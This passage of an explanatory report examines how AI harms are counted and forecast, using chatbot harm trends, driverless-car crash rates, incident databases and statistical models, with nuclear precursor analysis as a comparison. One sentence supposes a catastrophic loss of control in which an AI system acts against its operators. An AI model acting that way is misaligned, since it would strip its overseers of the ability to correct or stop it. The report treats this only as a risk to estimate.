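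Yearly totals also hide a fall in the second half of 2025, so a reader who saw only those totals would think the problem was still growing. In the researchers' figures, the number of undesired conversations climbed until July and then dropped sharply as the newer models arrived. By December there were about 29,000 a week, slightly fewer than in January 2024, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and reversal like this.

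### Harms that could not be classified

The researchers labelled three of the paper's other cases Unclassifiable. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, the best source was the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches. It recorded 117 breaches at large financial organisations in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the drop at large firms mostly to noise and to changes in who contributes data to Verizon. No source separated attacks that used AI from other attacks. Exposure was even harder to measure, because it would have to include every failed attack, and firms usually deal with those privately.

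The second case was wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition error. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. The AIID had six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, but the 2024 entries described between 15 and 71 wrongful arrests. Nobody keeps a systematic count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them, so the researchers had to estimate exposure by extrapolating from a survey that ended in 2020, when 54 of 268 cities used the technology.

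The researchers came closer to an answer for deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but there is no earlier figure to compare because the FBI first gave AI its own section in that year's report. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and nobody knows how many people saw a scam and ignored it. The researchers thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses, but declined to put a number on either trend.

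In all three cases, either someone is trying to cause harm or the police are working out of public view, so there is no public count of attempts. Better incident databases would improve the count of harms, but they would not supply the number of attempts to divide it by.

### Driverless cars

Exposure is much easier to measure for driverless cars. Waymo, the largest operator, publishes its mileage, and American regulations require companies to report crashes.

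Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported driverless-car crashes across the industry in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged only property. They estimated that driverless cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The crash rate therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, even though the count nearly doubled. Their program assigned a probability of 91% to Mitigating.

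The mileage is less certain than the crash count. For 2025, the researchers scaled up Waymo's mileage using its share of the industry, which they took as the average of its 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using only the lower share and about 7.5 using only the higher one, both below the 2024 rate.

A change in the reporting rules is harder to account for, because it came halfway through 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required these reports since 2021. Companies originally had to report every driverless crash with any property damage. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) sets out the narrower rule that took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must still report crashes that put someone in hospital, set off an airbag, hit a pedestrian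 or cyclist, or end with a vehicle being towed. They now have to report a minor crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the driverless car struck something.

Some of the fall from 9.4 to 5.4 may be a fall in the reporting rate, because NHTSA now requires fewer reports. Since June 2025, a robotaxi's operator no longer has to report it if a van scrapes the stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage. The operator still has to report it if the robotaxi scrapes the van. NHTSA also stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. The size of the effect is unclear, though many reports concern trivial bumps. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour.

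NHTSA publishes separate data files for the periods before and after the change. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that hosts them, warns that the counts are not adjusted for exposure and that companies do not have to disclose their mileage or fleet size. The order exists to help investigators find defects, and uneven reporting requirements may be adequate for that purpose. In May 2026, after a public consultation, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. It expects about 5,425 driverless crash reports a year, roughly five times the 2025 count. That increase alone would not show whether the cars had become more dangerous.

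After the rule change, Waymo (2025) dropped the comparison with human drivers that covered crashes of every severity, because no data on human drivers have the same lopsided reporting threshold. It still compares crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, since those are reportable under both versions of the rule.

### How much safer is Waymo?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That rate is 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

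Waymo's researchers calculate the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same cities. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road being compared, which leaves out freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers raise the human rate to compensate. They also adjust for location, because a taxi service spends more time than most drivers in busy districts, where crashes are more common.

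These steps change the size of Waymo's advantage, but Waymo would still have one without them. If police records contain 68% of injury crashes, correcting for under-reporting multiplies the human rate by about 1.47. Without that correction, the benchmark would be around 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The correction is a national average, and Waymo concedes that under-reporting may differ in the cities where it operates.

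The human benchmark for injury crashes varies between cities far more than Waymo's rate does. Waymo's rate runs from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles, mostly because the benchmark is higher in San Francisco.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body backed by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Its researchers removed Waymo crashes too minor for a person to have reported to the police, instead of raising the human figures to allow for unreported crashes. Waymo had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes per mile than human drivers. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous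 Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over nearly 50 million miles up to December 2024. It puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The study's results vary by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The whole comparison includes 64 Waymo crashes, so a few more or fewer could change a city's result. The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage, because California police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are.

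The comparison also has limited uses. Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, so the results do not apply to rural highways or to another company's cars. The benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious injuries and deaths reflects about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. This is strong evidence of a large reduction, but three crashes are too few to measure a trend in Waymo's own rate.

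Still, the objections are about the size of the effect and where it applies, and anyone with the data can recalculate the answer under different assumptions. A similar calculation is not possible for chatbots, because their makers do not publish figures on use and harm comparable to miles driven and crashes.

### Incidents against usage

For generative AI as a whole, the closest equivalent to a crash rate per mile comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover AI agents. The report builds one index of incidents and another of usage, and compares their growth from 2023 to 2025.

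The incident index averages four series: AIID entries about generative AI, lawsuits, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts double. Each series is measured relative to its first year. By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.3 times its 2023 level. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% over the two years.

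To see whether any one source was responsible, the researchers recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and then without each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. The exception left out the AIID and the lawsuits, and depended on company disclosures, which had hardly any data for 2023.

A test like this can expose one odd series, but it can't detect a bias that several series share. A recorded count divided by exposure depends on both the harm rate and the reporting rate, so it can fall because either one does. The AIID's entries on generative AI roughly doubled over the period while business spending on models grew 25-fold. A small group of editors working from news stories could hardly have recorded 25 times as many incidents, even if that many had happened. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AIID is growing, and that it far outweighs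 the effect of greater press attention. If so, the true harm rate has fallen by less than the ratio of entries to spending suggests.

The company disclosures have the opposite problem, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations. They also include misuse that the company stopped before it did any harm. Trout and colleagues could make only one comparison within a single company, OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may be hiding a larger improvement, but this comparison gives much weaker support to the idea that AI is rapidly becoming safer per use.

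The researchers call their conclusion "directional but not definitive". They have three annual data points, some series lack figures for 2023, and the incident index counts prevented harm and harm alleged in court alongside harm that happened. The usage index is also distorted, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question and Google runs AI on every search. The volume of data processed can therefore grow much faster than the number of occasions on which something could go wrong.

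The index also weights every incident in a series equally, although the worst cases seem to be getting worse. Trout and colleagues contrast an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with recent lawsuits over deaths and a Minnesota solar company's claim that false statements by Google's AI search cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss per incident rose fivefold, the expected loss per use would not change.

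## Can the number of future incidents be forecast from past counts?

The number of recorded AI incidents depends on usage and press attention as well as harm, but it may still be predictable. Insurers forecast claims, and epidemiologists forecast reported cases, without knowing every cause behind the totals. Several groups have now tried to forecast the number of AI incidents entered in a database, which is a narrower task than forecasting the amount of harm.

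### Counting independent events

The simplest model treats incidents as independent events that happen at some average rate. The number in a given period then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average number per period. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, counted 75 incidents involving self-driving cars in the AIID over 128 months, or 0.59 a month. With that average, the formula gives a 56% chance that a month has no incidents. In fact, 57% of the months had none.

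Poisson regression lets the average change over time. For yearly counts, the usual form is

log λ = a + b × year

so the expected count grows by the same factor, e^b, every year. One AIID dataset gives totals of 98, 149 and 215 for 2022, 2023 and 2024. A Poisson regression on those three numbers finds growth of about 48% a year, and predicts 319 incidents for 2025 and about 2,240 for 2030. The 2030 figure depends almost entirely on b. If growth were 38% a year instead, it would be about 1,500.

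More elaborate time-series models need more data than the 14 yearly totals in Stanford HAI's chart of the AIID. *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (2026), a paper on forecasting how often people report seeing particular software flaws, puts the minimum for one common family, ARIMA, at around 50 observations. With fewer, a single spike can look like a trend, and the forecast can fall below zero. Even with 128 months of data, Abraham and colleagues' ARIMA forecast of 0.8 self-driving car incidents a month had a 95% interval that extended below zero, from −0.9 to 2.5.

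### When incidents come in clusters

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the predicted range is narrow relative to the total when the total is large. If 319 were the right average for 2025, about 90% of outcomes would fall between 290 and 348. That range doesn't account for uncertainty about the growth rate, and it assumes that one incident doesn't make another more likely, which is often false. Scammers copy a trick that works, reporters look for more cases after a famous one, and an editor who finds one election deepfake may look for others.

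*Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) has an extreme example from a neighbouring field. Of the 859 data breaches in its six-year dataset, 155 both happened and were reported in December 2022.

The negative binomial model adds a term for this kind of clustering:

variance = μ + αμ²

Here μ is the expected count and α measures the extra scatter. When α is zero, the model reduces to the Poisson. Suppose a regulator expects 42 reports a month. Under a Poisson model, about one month in twenty would bring more than 53 reports. With α at 0.1, that threshold rises to about 69, so an office staffed to handle 53 would fall behind more often than one month in twenty.

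Abraham and colleagues found that the extra term was hardly needed for self-driving car incidents, since the variance of the counts was only 1.2 times the mean. It was needed for deepfakes, because the monthly counts varied 1.85 times as much as a Poisson model predicts, even after the researchers had allowed for time, media attention and the availability of deepfake software. They attributed this to cases such as the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024, which can set off a burst of attention.

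### Why the latest months look too low

Incidents take time to reach a database, so the most recent months are always incomplete. A chart drawn in June will usually show a drop in May, even if incidents didn't fall. Epidemiologists had the same problem with AIDS, and later with COVID-19, because cases reached the health authorities weeks or months after diagnosis. Their solution is nowcasting, which means estimating the present from partial data and a record of past delays. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) applies this method to cyberattacks, using data from a company that models risks for insurers.

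Take an invented database in which every incident arrives within two months of the month it happened. At the end of May it looks like this:

| Month of incident | Entered the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total so far | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| February | 12 | 7 | 5 | 24 | 24 |
| March | 13 | 8 | 5 | 26 | 26 |
| April | 14 | 10 | not yet known | 24 | 30 |
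| May | 17 | not yet known | not yet known | 17 | 34 |

The totals so far suggest that incidents peaked in March. But in the three complete months, 35 of 70 incidents arrived in the same month and another 21 a month later. April's 24 are therefore probably about 80% of its final total, and May's 17 about 50%:

nowcast = count so far / share that has usually arrived by now

This gives 30 for April and 34 for May, so incidents have probably been rising all along. The May figure is uncertain because each incident recorded early or late changes it by two. When only a fifth of a month's incidents have been recorded, each one changes the estimate by five.

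Abraham and colleagues made this correction for deepfakes. Among incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% appeared within four months. They scaled up the counts for the last four months, multiplying the most recent counts by as much as five. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days, and they corrected the last six months.

Those delays run from the incident to the news report. An editor can then take much longer to enter the case in the database. In Atherton's batch from May to July 2026, 119 of the first 122 entries have a date. Of these, 72 are dated 2026, 37 are dated 2025 and 10 are older. At least 47 of the 119 (39%) were therefore entered more than four months after the event. The batch covers all kinds of incident, so it doesn't directly test the deepfake figure, but it suggests that a correction for slow news reports alone will be too small.

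The method also relies on future delays resembling past ones. If an editor starts working through old local newspapers, as Atherton did for Kosovo, the usual share no longer applies. McGregor, who co-wrote the paper, told the NIST workshop in May 2026 that nowcasting AI incidents was possible "but also super hard".

### A forecast to 2030

The most detailed attempt to forecast the AIID's total came from a hackathon that Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, held with BlueDot Impact in November 2025. The winning team revised its work in January 2026. Its main forecast was that recorded incidents could increase 6 to 11 times within five years.

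The team began with a Poisson regression on yearly totals. Because growth had sped up around 2021, it let the trend change slope in that year, and it gave recent years more weight. A further adjustment stopped the forecast from dipping in its first year. For the incomplete current year, the team scaled up the count so far by the share of a typical year's incidents that fall in the same months. This accounts for the months still to come, but only crudely for incidents entered late, and the team listed a proper correction for those delays as future work.

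A second model divided each year's total among the seven risk domains of the MIT scheme, such as misinformation and malicious use. It gave extra weight to recent years and to domains whose share had just jumped. It then blended the result with long-run averages and an equal split so that one odd year would not dominate. The model also prevented each domain's count from falling from one forecast year to the next.

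Finally, the team ran many simulations that varied the growth rate, the scatter around it and the split between domains. The median forecast is the middle result, and the prediction interval is the range that contains the central 90% of results.

| Year | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 302 |
| 2026 | 438 |
| 2027 | 628 |
| 2028 | 907 |
| 2029 | 1,318 |
| 2030 | 1,902 |

The interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500. Each year's median is 43% to 45% above the previous year's, which is close to the growth between 2023 and 2024. Although the model is complex, its yearly totals are nearly the same as those from extending a constant growth rate.

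The team got "6 to 11 times" by comparing the 2030 interval with 215, which it described as the 2025 count. But its table lists 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the median for 2025. Relative to 302, the interval implies an increase of about 4 to 8 times over five years, with a median of 6.3.

### The backtests

The team checked its method with backtests, which forecast a past year using only data from earlier years. It compared the results with a naive baseline, the average count for the previous three years scaled up by recent growth.

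| Year | Model | Recorded | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 7 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 29 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 11 |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for the baseline. But the baseline was closer in 2022 and in 2023, when it predicted about 128 incidents. The model's lower average error comes entirely from 2024, when the baseline predicted 160 and was off by 55.

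That baseline is also easy to beat when counts are growing fast, because a three-year average is centred two years before the forecast year and the baseline adds only one year's growth. A fairer rule of thumb would take the previous year's count and assume that year's growth rate continues. For 2024, this gives 149 × (149/98), or about 227, an error of 12, compared with 11 for the full model.

The tests also used information that a forecaster would not have had at the time. The team put the bend at 2021 because it could see what happened afterwards, and it took the totals from the 2025 version of the database, which includes some incidents that editors added years late. Weekly snapshots of the AIID go back to March 2021, so a stricter backtest could give the model only what the database held at the time.

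The prediction intervals are the weakest part. The team tried different settings for how uncertain growth should be, found that a low setting gave an interval that missed the 2023 count, and chose one whose intervals contained the counts for all three years. They therefore used the same three years to set the width of the intervals and to test them. Even without the tuning, three successes would prove little, because intervals with only a 70% chance of containing each year's count would contain all three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Each test was also of a forecast one year ahead, whereas the headline figure is for 2030.

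The team acknowledged that incidents grow indefinitely in its model but would probably level off once everyone who wants AI has it. The supply of editors may be a tighter limit on the count. The team said one person had compiled half of the database's reports. Editors added 148 incidents in the three months to July 2026, or 1.6 a day. Unless they automate the work, they would need to add more than five a day to record 1,902 incidents for 2030. They could also group similar cases, which would lower the count without preventing any harm.

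### How the forecast has done

The team's median forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, but Stanford HAI counted 362. The forecast was 17% too low, even though the team made it ten months into the year.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the data. The team counted 215 incidents for 2024, while Stanford HAI counted 233, perhaps because the team left out incidents that had no MIT label yet. Comparing growth rates avoids most of this problem. The team predicted a 40% rise for 2025, and Stanford HAI's figures show a 55% rise.

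The 2025 total is still changing. An analysis reported by the trade magazine Voice&Data had put it at 346. Stanford HAI's count of 362 probably predates the 37 incidents dated 2025 that editors added from May onwards, and including those would bring the total to about 400. The error of a forecast for 2025 therefore depends on which version of the count it was meant to predict.

It is too early to score the forecast of 438 incidents for 2026, which looks high but is still possible. The database added 336 incidents between the start of February and 19 September. If about 60% of them happened in 2026, as in the batch from May to July, it held roughly 200 incidents for the year by 19 September. At the summer's pace it will hold about 300 by the end of December, and late entries will continue through 2027.

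The forecasts by domain did worse. Using the MIT group's labels, Booth (2026) reported in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while malicious use had grown the most, to eight times its 2022 level. The team had predicted that misinformation would rise from 40 to 64, discrimination would rise from 26 to 37, and malicious use would dip from 83 to 76. The predicted dip was probably a side effect of smoothing the shares, because several of the smallest domains jumped in the same year. The team correctly expected a rise in harms from people's relationships with chatbots. Late entries may have changed these results since Booth's article appeared in January 2026, but policymakers should be wary of the team's advice to set priorities by these forecasts.

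### Other statistical forecasts

Abraham and colleagues used three standard methods to forecast deepfake incidents for the 12 months from October 2025. All three used the same data, in which incidents had averaged 13.2 a month over the previous eight months.

| Method | Forecast per month | 95% interval | How it treats the recent surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | As a peak that has passed |
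| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | As a swing around a new, higher level |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | As the start of lasting growth |

The highest and lowest intervals don't overlap. Each interval accounts for error only if its method is right, and the choice of method matters far more than the error within each method. The researchers reported an average of 9.3 incidents a month but recommended planning for several scenarios. The lowest forecast already looks wrong, because Atherton's batch from May to July 2026 includes 27 scams and impersonations and 12 cases of sexual imagery, many of them deepfakes. These categories don't match the researchers' closely enough to tell which of the other two forecasts was more accurate.

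In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) forecast further ahead from the OECD monitor's data. They used exponential smoothing, which carries forward an average weighted towards recent months. Their worst case for 2030 was more than 2,500 incidents and hazards a month, their middle case was about 1,000, and their best case was a fall below the level when they wrote. They tied these cases to how strictly governments regulate AI but gave no probabilities, so almost any outcome would fit one of them.

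The data behind that forecast have since changed. Cebrian and colleagues found a peak of 844 incidents a month in early 2024, but their series ended the month before the OECD changed its classification software. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports 435 a month for the start of 2026. This drop of about half may reflect fewer incidents or stricter software.

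### When a count settles a forecasting question

Forecasting platforms ask people to estimate the probability of future events, and an incident database can provide the count that settles a question. On the public platform Good Judgment Open (2026), the drug company Roche asked how many healthcare-related incidents and hazards the OECD monitor would show for February to May 2026. The monitor showed 59 for the same months in 2024 and 103 in 2025.

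| Answer | Crowd's probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% |
| 75 to 104 | 7% |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% |
| 165 or more | 2% |

Another year of 75% growth would have brought the total to 180, which the crowd thought very unlikely. But its forecast was still changing, and the probability it gave to a total of 105 to 134 had risen by 52.5 percentage points in a single day. The platform was to resolve the question from the OECD's chart once the May figures were available.

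A forecaster who understood AI in medicine perfectly could still get a question like this wrong, because the answer also depends on how the OECD's software counts events. If 125 distinct healthcare events made the news and the software counted a tenth of them twice, because coverage resumed after the four-day window had closed, the total would be about 138 and the answer would move up a band. A change in how the language model assigns events to industries could have the same effect.

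A forecast of how many incidents will be added to the AI Incident Database (AIID) would depend on its editors. Atherton's search of the Kosovo press produced most of the 15 or more Kosovo entries among the 148 added between May and July 2026. Because of that search, a bet on fewer than 140 additions in that period would have lost. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and the answer could change the count enough to decide a close forecast. Anyone can submit incidents, so a forecaster with money at stake could also find and submit some to try to raise the count.

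Question writers can reduce these problems by stating whether the date of the event or the date of entry counts, naming the day on which they will read the total, and saving a copy of the database when they open the question. These steps make the answer clear but don't improve the number as a measure of harm.

### What the counts are good for

Counts work best as base rates, which forecasters then adjust for the specifics of a case. AIID editors have recently added between 100 and 150 incidents a quarter, so anyone who expects 400 in the next quarter needs a specific reason, such as a new automated system for adding them. For narrower types of incident, the Poisson formula turns an average into a probability. An average of 0.59 self-driving car incidents a month gives about a 44% chance that the database will gain at least one from a given month, or more now that there are more such cars.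 Past counts can't provide a base rate for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Past counts give base rates for incident records, which can be almost unrelated to how often the underlying events occur. Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's monthly self-driving car incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that the two always moved together. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to almost nothing, while the AIID's count rose because the press was covering the story. The state could therefore have learned very little about crashes from even a perfect forecast of the AIID's counts.

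The share of each type of harm can be more informative than the total number of incidents. If editors record twice as many incidents of every type, the counts double but the shares stay the same. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for about half of recorded incidents, and that the share of incidents caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021. A company could reasonably use these findings to decide which staff to train first. However, shares also shift when the press loses interest in a subject, and a share can fall while the number of cases rises. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks 14 themes by share and describes the results as patterns of media coverage.

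For a regulator planning its workload, the recorded count is the right quantity to forecast, because staff have to read every report that arrives, however much of the real harm the reports capture. But the total alone isn't enough. Cebrian and colleagues simulated an office that receives an average of 25 reports a month from the public, 12 from organised testing events and 5 from experts. They chose these rates, and the effort each kind of report takes, to look plausible. With their settings, the five expert reports take about as much work as the 25 from the public, so a forecast of 42 reports would be of little use without a breakdown by source.

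The regulator's choices affect how many reports it gets. In the simulation, an office that always prioritized the most serious report dealt better with high-impact risks, which were mostly reported by experts, but tended to neglect systemic problems reported by the public. Cebrian and colleagues warn that people whose reports go unanswered may stop sending them. The count of public complaints would then fall, and a forecaster using past counts would predict a further fall.

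## Can small failures and near misses warn of a disaster that has not yet happened?

Nobody has yet recorded a catastrophic loss of control over AI, in which a system acts against its operators on a scale that they cannot reverse. Its probability may still be above zero, but forecasters cannot estimate it from a base rate, which requires at least a few past events. Statisticians, insurers and nuclear engineers have long estimated the chance of disasters that happen rarely or never, and some of their methods apply to AI better than others.

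### What a clean record proves

Suppose every incident has the same small chance, p, of turning into a catastrophe. The chance that none of n incidents does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common way to set an upper limit on p is to find the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the roughly 1,700 incidents in the AIID, the limit is 3/1,700, or about 0.18% per incident, though the true chance could be far lower.

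The limit is not very reassuring, because a record with no catastrophes doesn't rule out a 0.18% chance that each incident becomes one. If the chance were that high, at 362 incidents a year, the AIID's count for 2025, we should expect about 0.64 catastrophes a year, or one every 19 months.

The calculation also treats all 1,700 incidents as trials of the same experiment. But a fake legal citation or a voice-cloning scam could not have led to a loss of control. If only 100 of the incidents could have escalated that far, the limit rises to 3%. The limit also applies only if future systems resemble past ones. Past incidents provide very little evidence about whether far more capable systems will cause a disaster.

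### When a few events cause most of the loss

Insurers often start from the size of past losses instead. In many fields, losses have a heavy tail, which means that rare, very large events make up much of the total. The usual formula for such a tail is

P(X > x) = (x / xmin)^(−a)

Here X is the loss from one event, xmin is the smallest loss that the formula covers, and a measures how quickly large losses become rare. A lower a means a heavier tail. Two values of a that look similar give very different forecasts for extreme losses:

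| Size of loss | Chance if a = 0.7 | Chance if a = 1.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 times the minimum | 20% | 6.3% | 3 |
| More than 100 times | 4% | 0.4% | 10 |
| More than 1,000 times | 0.8% | 0.025% | 32 |

An analyst needs a lot of data to tell these two values apart. The standard error of an estimate of a is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of losses. With 50 losses and an estimate of 0.95, the 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 1.21, which includes both values. Across that interval, the chance of a loss 1,000 times the minimum ranges from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 4,000.

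When a is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average loss. The average of the losses so far keeps jumping as larger losses occur, and a decade without large losses is little help in predicting the next decade.

Researchers who fitted these curves to data breaches reached different results. In 2010 Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated a at about 0.7 for the number of people whose data a breach exposes. A few years later Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found that a log-normal curve, whose tail eventually thins out, described a decade of American breaches. The two curves can look alike over the range of past breaches but give very different probabilities for a breach ten times larger than any so far.

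For nuclear accidents, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Sornette estimated a at 0.55 for the period after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By their figures, the Fukushima disaster of 2011 cost more than the other 173 accidents in their data combined. They concluded that the largest accidents were worse than even this heavy tail implied, perhaps because an accident escalates uncontrollably past a certain point. A forecaster who fitted the curve to smaller accidents would have underestimated the largest.

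Nobody can fit a curve of this kind to the AIID as it stands, because its standard fields do not include the size of the loss.

### How the nuclear industry scores near misses

A nuclear plant can come close to a serious accident without hurting anyone, so a count of injuries can miss the danger. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have cracked nozzles and a damaged lid on its reactor vessel, along with weaknesses in its emergency cooling. No one was injured, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculated that these faults together had added about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel.

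Davis-Besse was a precursor, a lesser event that shares part of the causal path to a disaster. The NRC has searched for precursors since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme just after the Three Mile Island accident. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. The law requires plant operators to report certain faults and events. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, checks these reports against fixed criteria, such as a loss of outside power, and discards about 85% of them. For each remaining case, an analyst alters a computer model of that plant so that whatever failed in the real event also fails in the model. The analyst then uses the model to calculate the probability that the rest of the plant's defences would have failed too.

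An invented example shows the arithmetic. A plant loses its outside power supply. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and if both fail, the staff have a 19 in 20 chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. The chance of core damage, given the power cut, is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 50,000

If one generator was already out for repair when the power failed, the first factor disappears and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. The two events look almost the same from outside, since the lights stayed on and nobody was hurt in either. Analysts therefore also search a plant's other reports for equipment that was out of service at the same time. Something close to the second case happened at the Catawba plant in 1996, when a storm cut the outside power while one generator was down for maintenance. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

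The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the calculated probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts narrowed these to 24 candidates and identified 10 precursors, one of which came from an inspection rather than a report (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Two of the 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, but a simple count would give them less than 3% of the weight.

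The early results suggest that the method roughly works. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recounts that the first study reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, which implied 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The 58 precursors from 1980 and 1981 implied only 0.16. Each precursor was less dangerous, partly because plants had added protective equipment after Three Mile Island, but precursors had not become rarer. American commercial reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another case of core damage. The first rate would have produced about ten cases in that time, and the second fewer than one.

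Even in this well-measured field, the number of mild events is a poor guide to the number of severe ones. Adding up Sattison's yearly figures for 1984 to 1997 gives the following totals:

| Chance of core damage | Number of precursors |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | 324 |
| At least 1 in 100,000 | 208 |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | 94 |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | 8 |
| At least 1 in 100 | 1 |

The number falls by a little over half between the second row and the third. A forecaster who expected the same proportional fall at each later step would have predicted about 42 events in the fourth row and 19 in the last. Part of the mismatch may come from the models, which the NRC revised several times over those years. For that reason, Sattison warns against reading overall risk trends from the reports.

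The programme has a more modest use, which is to help inspectors identify problems they can act on without extrapolating to the probability of a meltdown. For example, Hunter found 16 precursors involving emergency generators in the three years to 2024, which ties the record for any three-year period.

### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that if they cut accidents at the base, deaths at the top would fall in proportion.

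That conclusion holds when the severity of an injury depends on luck. A worker who slips on an oily staircase may walk away or break their neck, and cleaning up the oil prevents both. But many minor injuries are cuts and strains, while workers more often die in vehicle crashes, explosions and falls from a height. Measures that prevent cuts, such as safer knives, don't prevent those deaths.

American statistics fit this objection. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2009 to 2.8 in 2019. The rate of fatal injuries for all workers was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. If the ratio between minor and fatal accidents were fixed, the fatal injury rate should also have fallen by about a fifth.

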